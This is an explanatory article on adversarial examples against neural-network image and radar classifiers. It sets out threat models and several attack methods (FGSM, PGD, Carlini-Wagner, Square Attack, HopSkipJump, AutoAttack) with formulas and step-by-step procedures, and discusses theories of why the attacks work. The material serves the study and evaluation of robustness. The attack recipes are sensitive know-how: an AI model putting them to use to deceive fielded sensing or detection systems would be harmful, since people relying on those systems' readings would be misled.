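# Adversarial examples: inputs that mislead neural networks but not people, and what they mean for fielding learned sensing tools

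## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still give the original answer. In the most familiar cases, two photographs look identical to a person, but an image-recognition network labels one correctly and the other as something unrelated. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognisers, spam filters, malware detectors and video classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes lidar (ranging by laser) and synthetic aperture radar (radar that forms a picture from echoes gathered along a flight path) in the image data this research covers. Existing defences all have known limits, and NIST still considers the problem an open challenge. It matters for any learned tool that relies on a sensor, because somebody may gain from a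 wrong reading.

### From input to label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, the list has 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values, one per pixel. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*). The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The class with the largest fraction is the label. Papers report that fraction as the model's confidence, but the calculation doesn't ensure that it matches how often the model is right.

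Training sets the weights, which are the model's parameters. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an input whose correct label is known. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training also uses a gradient, a list with one slope per parameter that shows how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter changes slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Training then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

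Backpropagation can just as well compute slopes for the pixels. In their MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write training and attack as two versions of one problem:

- Training: choose parameters θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from an allowed set Δ, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

Here x is the input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The attacker needs only the methods used to train networks, applied to the input. The allowed set Δ limits which perturbations the attacker can use. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture with a different one, and a changed label would then be correct.

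### Budgets, attackers and scores

Most research defines Δ by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on an MNIST digit, each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which most people would see as faint grain if they saw it at all. If every pixel changes by that much, the ℓ2 distance is √784 × 8 = 224 levels. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 224 levels could instead change one pixel from nearly black to nearly white. Neither norm measures what people notice. Mądry and colleagues say that Δ should depend on the problem, and they list small rotations and shifts as changes that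 the usual norms do not capture.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who knows the model's internal parameters can use them in a white-box attack, while a black-box attack works without them, perhaps by sending inputs and reading the outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box attacks between the two, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. The attacker's goal is any wrong label in an untargeted attack and a specific, chosen label in a targeted one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, uses the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific" for the same distinction.

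Three numbers recur in the results: clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate. In an invented test run, a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Someone then attacks every image within the budget, and the model still labels 360 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 36%. The attack flipped 540 of the 900 images that had been right, which is a success rate of 60%. If the aim had been one particular wrong label, and only 180 of the 900 had received it, the success rate for the same run would be 20%. Papers also differ in what they divide by. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) defines success as the fraction of target images that the method causes a network to misclassify, and a reader has to check whether that count includes images the network already got wrong. Robust accuracy is measured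 with a particular attack, and a better attack may lower it.

### The discovery

People evaded learned filters well before deep learning. NIST traces early instances to a theoretical paper from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently developed the method the field still uses, in which an attacker uses a model's gradients to find changes to an input that will mislead the model.

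In computer security, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, attacked classifiers that sort malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a maximum number that served as a budget. With false alarms held at 0.5%, five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The attacker did nearly as well without seeing the target model, by training a stand-in, or surrogate model, on 100 files that the target had labelled. Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction. Adding a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files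 allowed the search to progress.

In a small image experiment from the same paper, a classifier mistakes a handwritten 3 for a 7. With the plain attack, the altered digit only weakly resembles a 7. With the added term, it looks like a blend of a 3 and a 7, and a person might well hesitate over it, so that image is a borderline case of an adversarial example.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. Their best-known figure shows randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly before the change and all labelled "ostrich" after it.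 The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, or less than two levels out of 255.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the picture that made the subject famous, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and moved every input value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss for that label rose from about 0.55 to about 5 or more.

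The change was about the size of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, it was made to the 32-bit numbers fed into the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit picture. Saving the panda as a normal image file would therefore have erased the attack. The panda is also only one picture, and the network was not very sure of it before the change, so the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues measured over whole test sets are better evidence. On MNIST, one type of network mislabelled 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, though people still read the digits easily.

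Adversarial examples can arise without any defect particular to those early networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 size of the input and d is the number of values in it. This distance is close to the smallest possible, and it shrinks relative to ‖x‖ as d grows. A single gradient step finds these examples with high probability. The proof covers networks of fixed depth before training, so it does not show how training changes the result.

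### An error, an unfamiliar scene, and a failure that someone searched for

Models also fail for other reasons, and people often confuse the different kinds of failure. The radar study by Goodwin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory includes all of them. The group simulated an aircraft circling 715 targets in four shapes (cylinder, cone, dome-topped cylinder and hourglass) and trained a network to identify the shape from the radar image. The basic version was right 89.6% of the time on targets held back from training.

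Much of the remaining tenth is ordinary error. From behind, the base of a cone and the base of a cylinder return similar echoes, so the network confuses them. Nobody caused these errors, and they should recur at about the same rate as long as the targets and viewing angles stay the same.

Unfamiliar conditions are a separate problem. Goodwin and colleagues list surroundings, sensor settings, viewing geometry, clutter and target materials as things that change a radar signature and are hard to cover in training data. A network trained on clean simulated shapes may do badly on a real object among trees, again without anyone intending it. The 89.6% does not show how badly. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call this a limitation of the usual framework, which scores a model by the fraction of mistakes it makes in testing, although the data it receives in use do not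 follow the distribution it was trained on.

An adversarial example is a failure that someone found by searching for it. For each held-out radar image, the group ran an algorithm that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The perturbations averaged 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The resulting inputs are very close to images that the network classifies correctly, in conditions it was trained on. How often such inputs occur in use depends on whether anyone is looking for them and what access they have. In practice, adversarial examples are not sharply separate from other failures. An opponent who knows that cones and cylinders look alike from behind can present the rear of the cone without computing a perturbation.

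NIST draws a similar distinction when it leaves plain inaccuracy outside the scope of adversarial machine learning. The distinction matters in practice because average accuracy on a test set, the usual evidence of a model's quality, covers ordinary error and very little else. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) states the assumption behind that average, which is that training and test examples all come independently from the same distribution. An attacker violates the same-distribution part by choosing an input that the distribution would almost never produce, and violates independence by reusing that input for as long as it works.

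If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the image has about 10³⁷⁴ neighbours. A test set of ten thousand images cannot usefully sample that neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, and an average gives these pockets almost no weight. Mądry and colleagues conclude that the existence of adversarial examples should not surprise anyone. Training minimises the average loss over the data, not the worst loss near each example.

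Testing a network on images with random noise does not show whether it will resist adversarial examples either, because a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change in a particular direction. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a tenth of the brightness range) caused no errors on the digits they used, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. Computed perturbations averaging 0.058 made the network misclassify every digit. In another comparison, the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable.

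### Where an input can be altered

The panda attack directly changed the numbers entering the network. In a fielded tool, those numbers are the product of several stages, starting with a physical scene, and an attacker may be able to reach only some of these stages. The radar system of Goodwin and colleagues illustrates them.

| Stage | In the radar system | What an attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
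| Scene | A target, with an aircraft circling it | The object or its surroundings |
| Sensor | The radar sends pulses and records the echoes | The signal that arrives at the receiver |
| Signal processing | Software turns the echoes into an image | Stored data or the finished image, given access to the computer |
| Network | The classifier produces scores and a label | The numbers at its input, as with the panda |
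| Decision | A person or program acts on the label | The label itself, which is ordinary hacking and needs no adversarial example |

An attacker can make an alteration near the top of the table without breaking in, but the alteration has to survive everything below it, which some can. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that attacks are possible without any access to the model. The AI company OpenAI describes an altered picture of a washer that a classifier still labelled "safe" after it was printed on plain paper and photographed with a phone.

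For radar, Goodwin and colleagues argued that the perturbation should be applied to the received signal, not to the pixels of the finished image, and they trained their network against such changes to the signal. They acknowledged that this falls short of simulating a real opponent, because a gradient spreads small variations across the whole signal, and that pattern may not match any bolt, groove or antenna that someone could add to a target.

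## How a misleading input is found, and why small changes suffice

A very small model is enough to show how an attacker finds an adversarial example. Suppose a model has three inputs, multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds up the results and subtracts 0.3. A positive score means label A and a negative score means label B. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) scores

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2

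so its label is A. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.05. Each weight is the slope of the score for its own input, so the attacker lowers the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The altered input (0.55, 0.35, 0.15) scores

2 × 0.55 − 3 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.1

and the label is now B. The score fell by 0.3, which is 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1), the budget times the sum of the weights with their signs dropped. No other change within the budget lowers it as far. Guessing works much less well: there are eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.05, and only one of them makes the score negative.

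### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel and moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the list of slopes, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The sizes of the slopes don't matter because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much another can change. The attack needs one backward pass through the network. It produced the panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon".

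For a linear model, FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, as in the three-input example. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model, which turns a linear score into a probability, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, FGSM raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, but FGSM computes them only once, at the original input. This matters most when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested FGSM on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes). They picked target labels at random and let the attack use whatever step size worked, and it produced the target label for 2% of the images.

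### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take a small step, recompute the slopes, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this with the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection just clips each pixel. Take a pixel with an original brightness of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the slope points upwards, the step takes it to 109 and the projection puts it back to 108. If the slope later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, which is impossible in a one-step attack. A second clip keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead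 shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured how much the extra steps strengthen an attack. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a network they had trained to withstand attacks. When the attacks had a budget of 8/255, the network labelled 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

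PGD searches for inputs with high loss, but the loss has many local maxima, so the search could easily get stuck at a low one. The usual precaution is to run the attack several times, each from a random point in the allowed region. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region would be, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that a few isolated ones might exist where such attacks wouldn't find them.

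The attacker, however, wants to change the label, and a high loss does not always mean a different label. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly labelled clothing images for each of several small networks. Among the networks trained on attacked images, average loss curves looked similar even where robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the label first changed distinguished these networks better.

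### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ for i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the network's scores before softmax turns them into fractions. Suppose the target is "cat", with a logit of 6, and "dog" has the highest logit, at 9. Then f is 3, and the search can lower it by closing the gap. With κ set to 0, f stops falling once "cat" overtakes "dog", and from then on the search only makes the perturbation smaller. A larger κ requires the target to win by a margin.

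The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the attack rarely changes the label, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for a good c separately for each image. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, whereas FGSM takes a single step. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the attack adjust w freely.

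Using logits helps the attack find smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst, the ordinary training loss used in earlier attacks, produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. When a network is very confident, softmax is almost flat, so the slope near the original image is tiny. They measured an average slope of about one millionth there and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places.

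The ℓ2 attack made Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen label to every image tested, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.96 from the original. That is less than the distance produced by changing one value from black to white, and the change is spread over an image with 268,203 values. With the ℓ∞ attack, the largest change to any value averaged 0.006, or about one and a half brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner also rounded the results to whole brightness levels and repaired any that stopped working, so the images still mislead the network after being saved as ordinary files.

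### Attacks that use only the model's answers

All of these methods need the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can train a surrogate model and attack that, or query the target and learn from its outputs. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

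*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple score-based attack. It first covers the image with thin vertical stripes, each brightened or darkened as much as the budget allows. Then it picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour in that square up or down to the limit, and sends the result to the model. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops when the model chooses a wrong label.

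Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. It misled ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on every photograph the network had labelled correctly, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so for at least half of the photographs the opening stripes misled the network before any search began. The square shape accounts for much of the speed. Convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a solid square fills more of those filters completely than the same number of scattered pixels. When the attack changed scattered pixels with independent signs, it needed 401 queries on average.

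HopSkipJump has only labels to work with, which carry far less information. It works on the boundary where the label changes:

1. Start from any image that already has the wrong label, and mix it with the original. Repeated halving finds the point between them where the label switches.
2. From that point, send the model many copies, each nudged slightly in a random direction. Count +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one.
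3. Average the nudges, weighted by those counts. The average points roughly along the gradient.
4. Step in that direction, then mix with the original again to return to the boundary, now closer to the original image.

The averaging works because a nudged input keeps the wrong label when the nudge leans towards that side of the boundary. For a nudge u from a point on the boundary of the three-input model, the sign of the answer depends only on whether 2u₁ − 3u₂ + u₃ is positive, and the average over many nudges recovers the direction of the weights. Chen and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true direction as the nudges shrink. The method needs many queries, which a service can limit or monitor. At the time, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and Chen and colleagues note that an operator could treat many near-identical images as fraud.

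### AutoAttack's four parts

A researcher choosing from so many attacks and settings can easily test a model with one that happens to fail on it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which runs the same way on every model. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

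- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the ordinary training loss, with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same steps with a different loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn. The loss divides the gap between the correct and the target logit by another gap between logits.
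- **Targeted FAB** looks for the nearest point across the boundary to each of nine wrong labels, so it minimises the size of the change, as Carlini and Wagner did.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients and gets 5,000 queries.

APGD-DLR divides one gap between logits by another because this ratio stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. Multiplying a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change any label, but it pushes the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the slopes to zero. PGD then has no slope to follow, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

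The four attacks fail in different places. The table shows the percentage of images still labelled correctly by that model, by models from Pang, Xiao and their colleagues, and by two from Mądry and colleagues.

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
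| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Pang's model would have seemed almost immune if tested with APGD-CE alone. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the attack that uses random squares reduced accuracy to 20.4%, which suggests that the model's gradients were misleading. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fits the conjecture about gradient attacks rather well, since the three attacks that use gradients give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. His MNIST model shows the conjecture's limit, because the attack that doesn't use gradients found adversarial examples that the others missed.

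Croce and Hein tested 49 models with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten points. The gain from AutoAttack is much smaller on models that don't distort their gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) replaced AutoAttack with 40 steps of PGD on a logit-based loss, which needs less compute, and noted that the resulting accuracy figures tend to be only about one point higher.

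### Why many tiny changes add up

The attack on the three-input model changed each input by 0.05, which would be about 13 brightness levels in a photograph. Changes to real photographs can be much smaller because there are so many more inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that a linear score gives every one of them a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the budget is 4/255. The worst-case shift is again the budget times the sum of the absolute weights:

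4/255 × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 23.6

If every value moves by the same amount but up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, here about 388, so the shift is about

4/255 × 388 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

Suppose the correct class in a two-class model leads by 10, giving it a confidence of 99.995%. Reducing that lead by 0.06 leaves the rounded figure unchanged, but reducing it by 23.6 lowers the confidence to about one in a million. Random noise would typically need an amplitude of more than 1,500 brightness levels to have the same effect, and the image has only 256 levels. This difference also explains why Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST network tolerated noise much larger than the perturbations that fooled it.

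Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from almost linear parts to make them easier to train. Before this, people had tended to blame the networks' extreme non-linearity.

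### Linear models that resist

A large n doesn't guarantee that a linear model is easy to fool, because the score may also grow with n. For example, a model that tells bright images from dark ones might have every weight at +0.01 and a bias that puts the boundary at medium grey. A bright image with all its values at 0.75 then scores 0.25 × 150,528 × 0.01, or about 376. The attacker can still shift the score by 23.6, but that is too little to flip the label. Flipping it takes a change of 0.25 per value, about 64 brightness levels, which anyone would see. Doubling the number of pixels wouldn't help the attacker, because it would double both the score and the shift.

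Splitting each pixel into four identical copies, each with a quarter of the original weight, shows the same thing. The number of inputs quadruples, but the score and the sum of absolute weights don't change, so the model is exactly as hard to fool as before.

How easily a linear model can be fooled depends on its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary. This is 0.033 for the three-input model and 0.25 for the bright-or-dark model. For the image model with a lead of 10, it is 10 / 1,505, or less than two brightness levels. The objection is therefore right that linearity and many inputs are not sufficient, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic. A model is easy to fool when it adds up many weak cues whose combined lead is small compared with how much an attacker could change it. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s shows that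 ordinary training can produce such a model.

### How straight a deep network is

The argument carries over to deep networks only if their scores change roughly linearly over the distance an attack covers. Carlini and Wagner checked this for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Mądry and colleagues found that with small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to reach nearly the same point as PGD.

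*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Networks with the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, are made of flat pieces joined at creases. If the strict form of the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The paper reports that they lie on different pieces, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more creases than a path in a random direction.

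The two findings are compatible because a path can bend slightly many times and still be nearly straight overall. The strict version of the explanation is wrong, but the loose version holds for small perturbation budgets and gets weaker as budgets grow. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which a linear model would have been less likely to err.

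### What theorems on random networks prove

For networks with random weights, mathematicians can prove that the path is straight enough. A random linear score gives the intuition. Its value at an input x is a sum of terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so it is typically about s‖x‖, where s is the typical size of a weight. Its gradient is the vector of weights, which has a Euclidean length of about s√d when x has d components. Dividing the score by the length of the gradient gives the distance to the boundary, about ‖x‖/√d.

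According to Daniely and Mehalel, a 2020 theorem established this distance (up to logarithmic factors) for fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth whose layers get narrower. Results in 2021 and 2023 removed the condition on width. A 2025 theorem covered convolutional networks, but at a larger distance and without showing how to find the examples. Daniely and Mehalel's own 2026 result closes both gaps under these assumptions:

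- The network sorts inputs into two classes, and its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they would be just before training.
- The number of layers is a constant, and the layers don't widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. This leaves out ReLU itself but admits smooth versions of it.
- No input value exceeds 1 in size, and most are not close to zero.

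One gradient step with an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d then flips the label with a probability of at least 95%. If the 150,528 values of a photograph are all around 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 194 and ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5. A step of that length, spread evenly, would change each value by about a third of a brightness level. This figure gives only the rough scale, because the theorem leaves open a constant factor that depends on the depth and the activation function.

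The proof closely follows the linear argument. The output at the starting point is at most some constant a. The gradient there has length at least C, and it changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the path therefore stays at or above 2C/3, and over the whole distance the output moves by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign.

Training could lengthen or shorten this distance. It pushes the scores of real images away from the boundary, but it also reshapes the gradients.

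### Crowded spheres and human eyes

Another geometric argument makes no assumption about the model. It starts from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional shapes. On an ordinary globe, a round region covering 1% of the surface has to be extended in every direction by about 1.4 times the globe's radius to cover half the surface. On a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, it has to be extended by only about 0.6% of the sphere's radius. Extending a region of any other shape that covers 1% of that sphere by the same distance also covers at least half the surface.

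If the sphere is the set of possible images and the region is the 1% that a classifier gets wrong, then at least half of all images lie very close to an error. For a photograph with values around 0.5, the distance is less than one brightness level per value. No classifier design can prevent this without lowering the error rate, and even that helps slowly.

The weak point is the assumption that images are spread evenly over a sphere. Real photographs have smooth surfaces, edges and repeated textures, and they fill only a tiny, structured part of the space of possible pixel values. How strongly concentration applies to them depends on the shape of that part, which nobody knows exactly.

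A harder objection is that the argument should also apply to people, since the eye takes in a very large number of values and people make mistakes. Yet people read the attacked images without trouble. One reply is that these images were made to mislead networks, and an attacker has no gradients for a human brain to use in PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which adversarial images affected neurons in primates, and other work in which people misread images made to fool networks, either when they had little time to look or when the images came from networks trained to be robust. These findings make it hard to claim that people are safe from every small change, but they don't support the idea that people are as easy to fool as an ordinary network.

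Comparing networks with the same number of inputs but different training provides a cleaner test. Mądry and colleagues trained one network design on MNIST in two ways. With ordinary training, FGSM at a budget of 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. With training on attacked images, the same design kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest version of PGD. Both networks had 784 inputs, so the number of inputs can't explain the difference. It must come from the patterns each network learned to use, including non-robust features, which predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse.

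Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, also attribute the vulnerability to training. They argue that adjusting all layers together to reduce one final loss leaves the classes badly arranged inside the network. They trained small networks one layer at a time, with a penalty that controlled how far apart examples of different classes lay compared with examples of the same class. Under attack, these networks lost accuracy more slowly than a network with standard training. The main experiments used only FGSM and random noise, on MNIST and on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images. FGSM is a much weaker attack than PGD or AutoAttack, so the result supports their explanation only modestly.

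## What networks learn in place of what people see

The training loss depends only on how well a network's outputs match the labels, so training rewards any pattern that predicts them. Suppose a faint grain in the fur predicts "cat" a little better than the ears do. A network that uses the grain gets a lower loss than one that uses the ears, although no person sorting the photographs would look at the grain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image collections contain many such patterns, and that adversarial perturbations can work by reversing them.

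### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

In their terms, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then define:

- **Useful:** the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero, so the feature tends to agree with the label.
- **Robust:** the average stays above zero even when an attacker adds the worst perturbation within the budget to each image.
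- **Useful but non-robust:** the feature agrees with the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the agreement.

For example, a feature for pointed ears might always be +1 or −1 and agree with the label on 90% of images, so its average product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker's changes to the pixels can shift the feature by no more than 0.1, the average is still at least 0.7. A feature for fine grain might agree with the label on 95% of images, for an average of 0.9. But the grain is so faint that pixel changes of the same size can shift this feature by 2, which lowers the average to −1.1. Ordinary training favours the grain because it predicts the label better on unaltered images, even though an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

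### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Pick another class for each training photograph, and perturb the photograph slightly until the network gives it that class.
3. Relabel the photograph with the new class. A picture that plainly shows a dog may now carry the label "frog".
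4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only, with no special precautions.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Each CIFAR-10 image could be changed by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, with its values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is a change of about 2.3 brightness levels each. The group ran the experiment with two ways of picking the new class, on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into a few broad categories.

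| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, every class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The most informative result is the 43.7% in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify the dogs in the test set as frogs. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned something else from the training pictures, and only the perturbations fit the new labels. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of frogs and help to identify them.

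This rules out the idea that all adversarial perturbations exploit meaningless quirks of one network. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when it can also use visible ones, or that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some don't.

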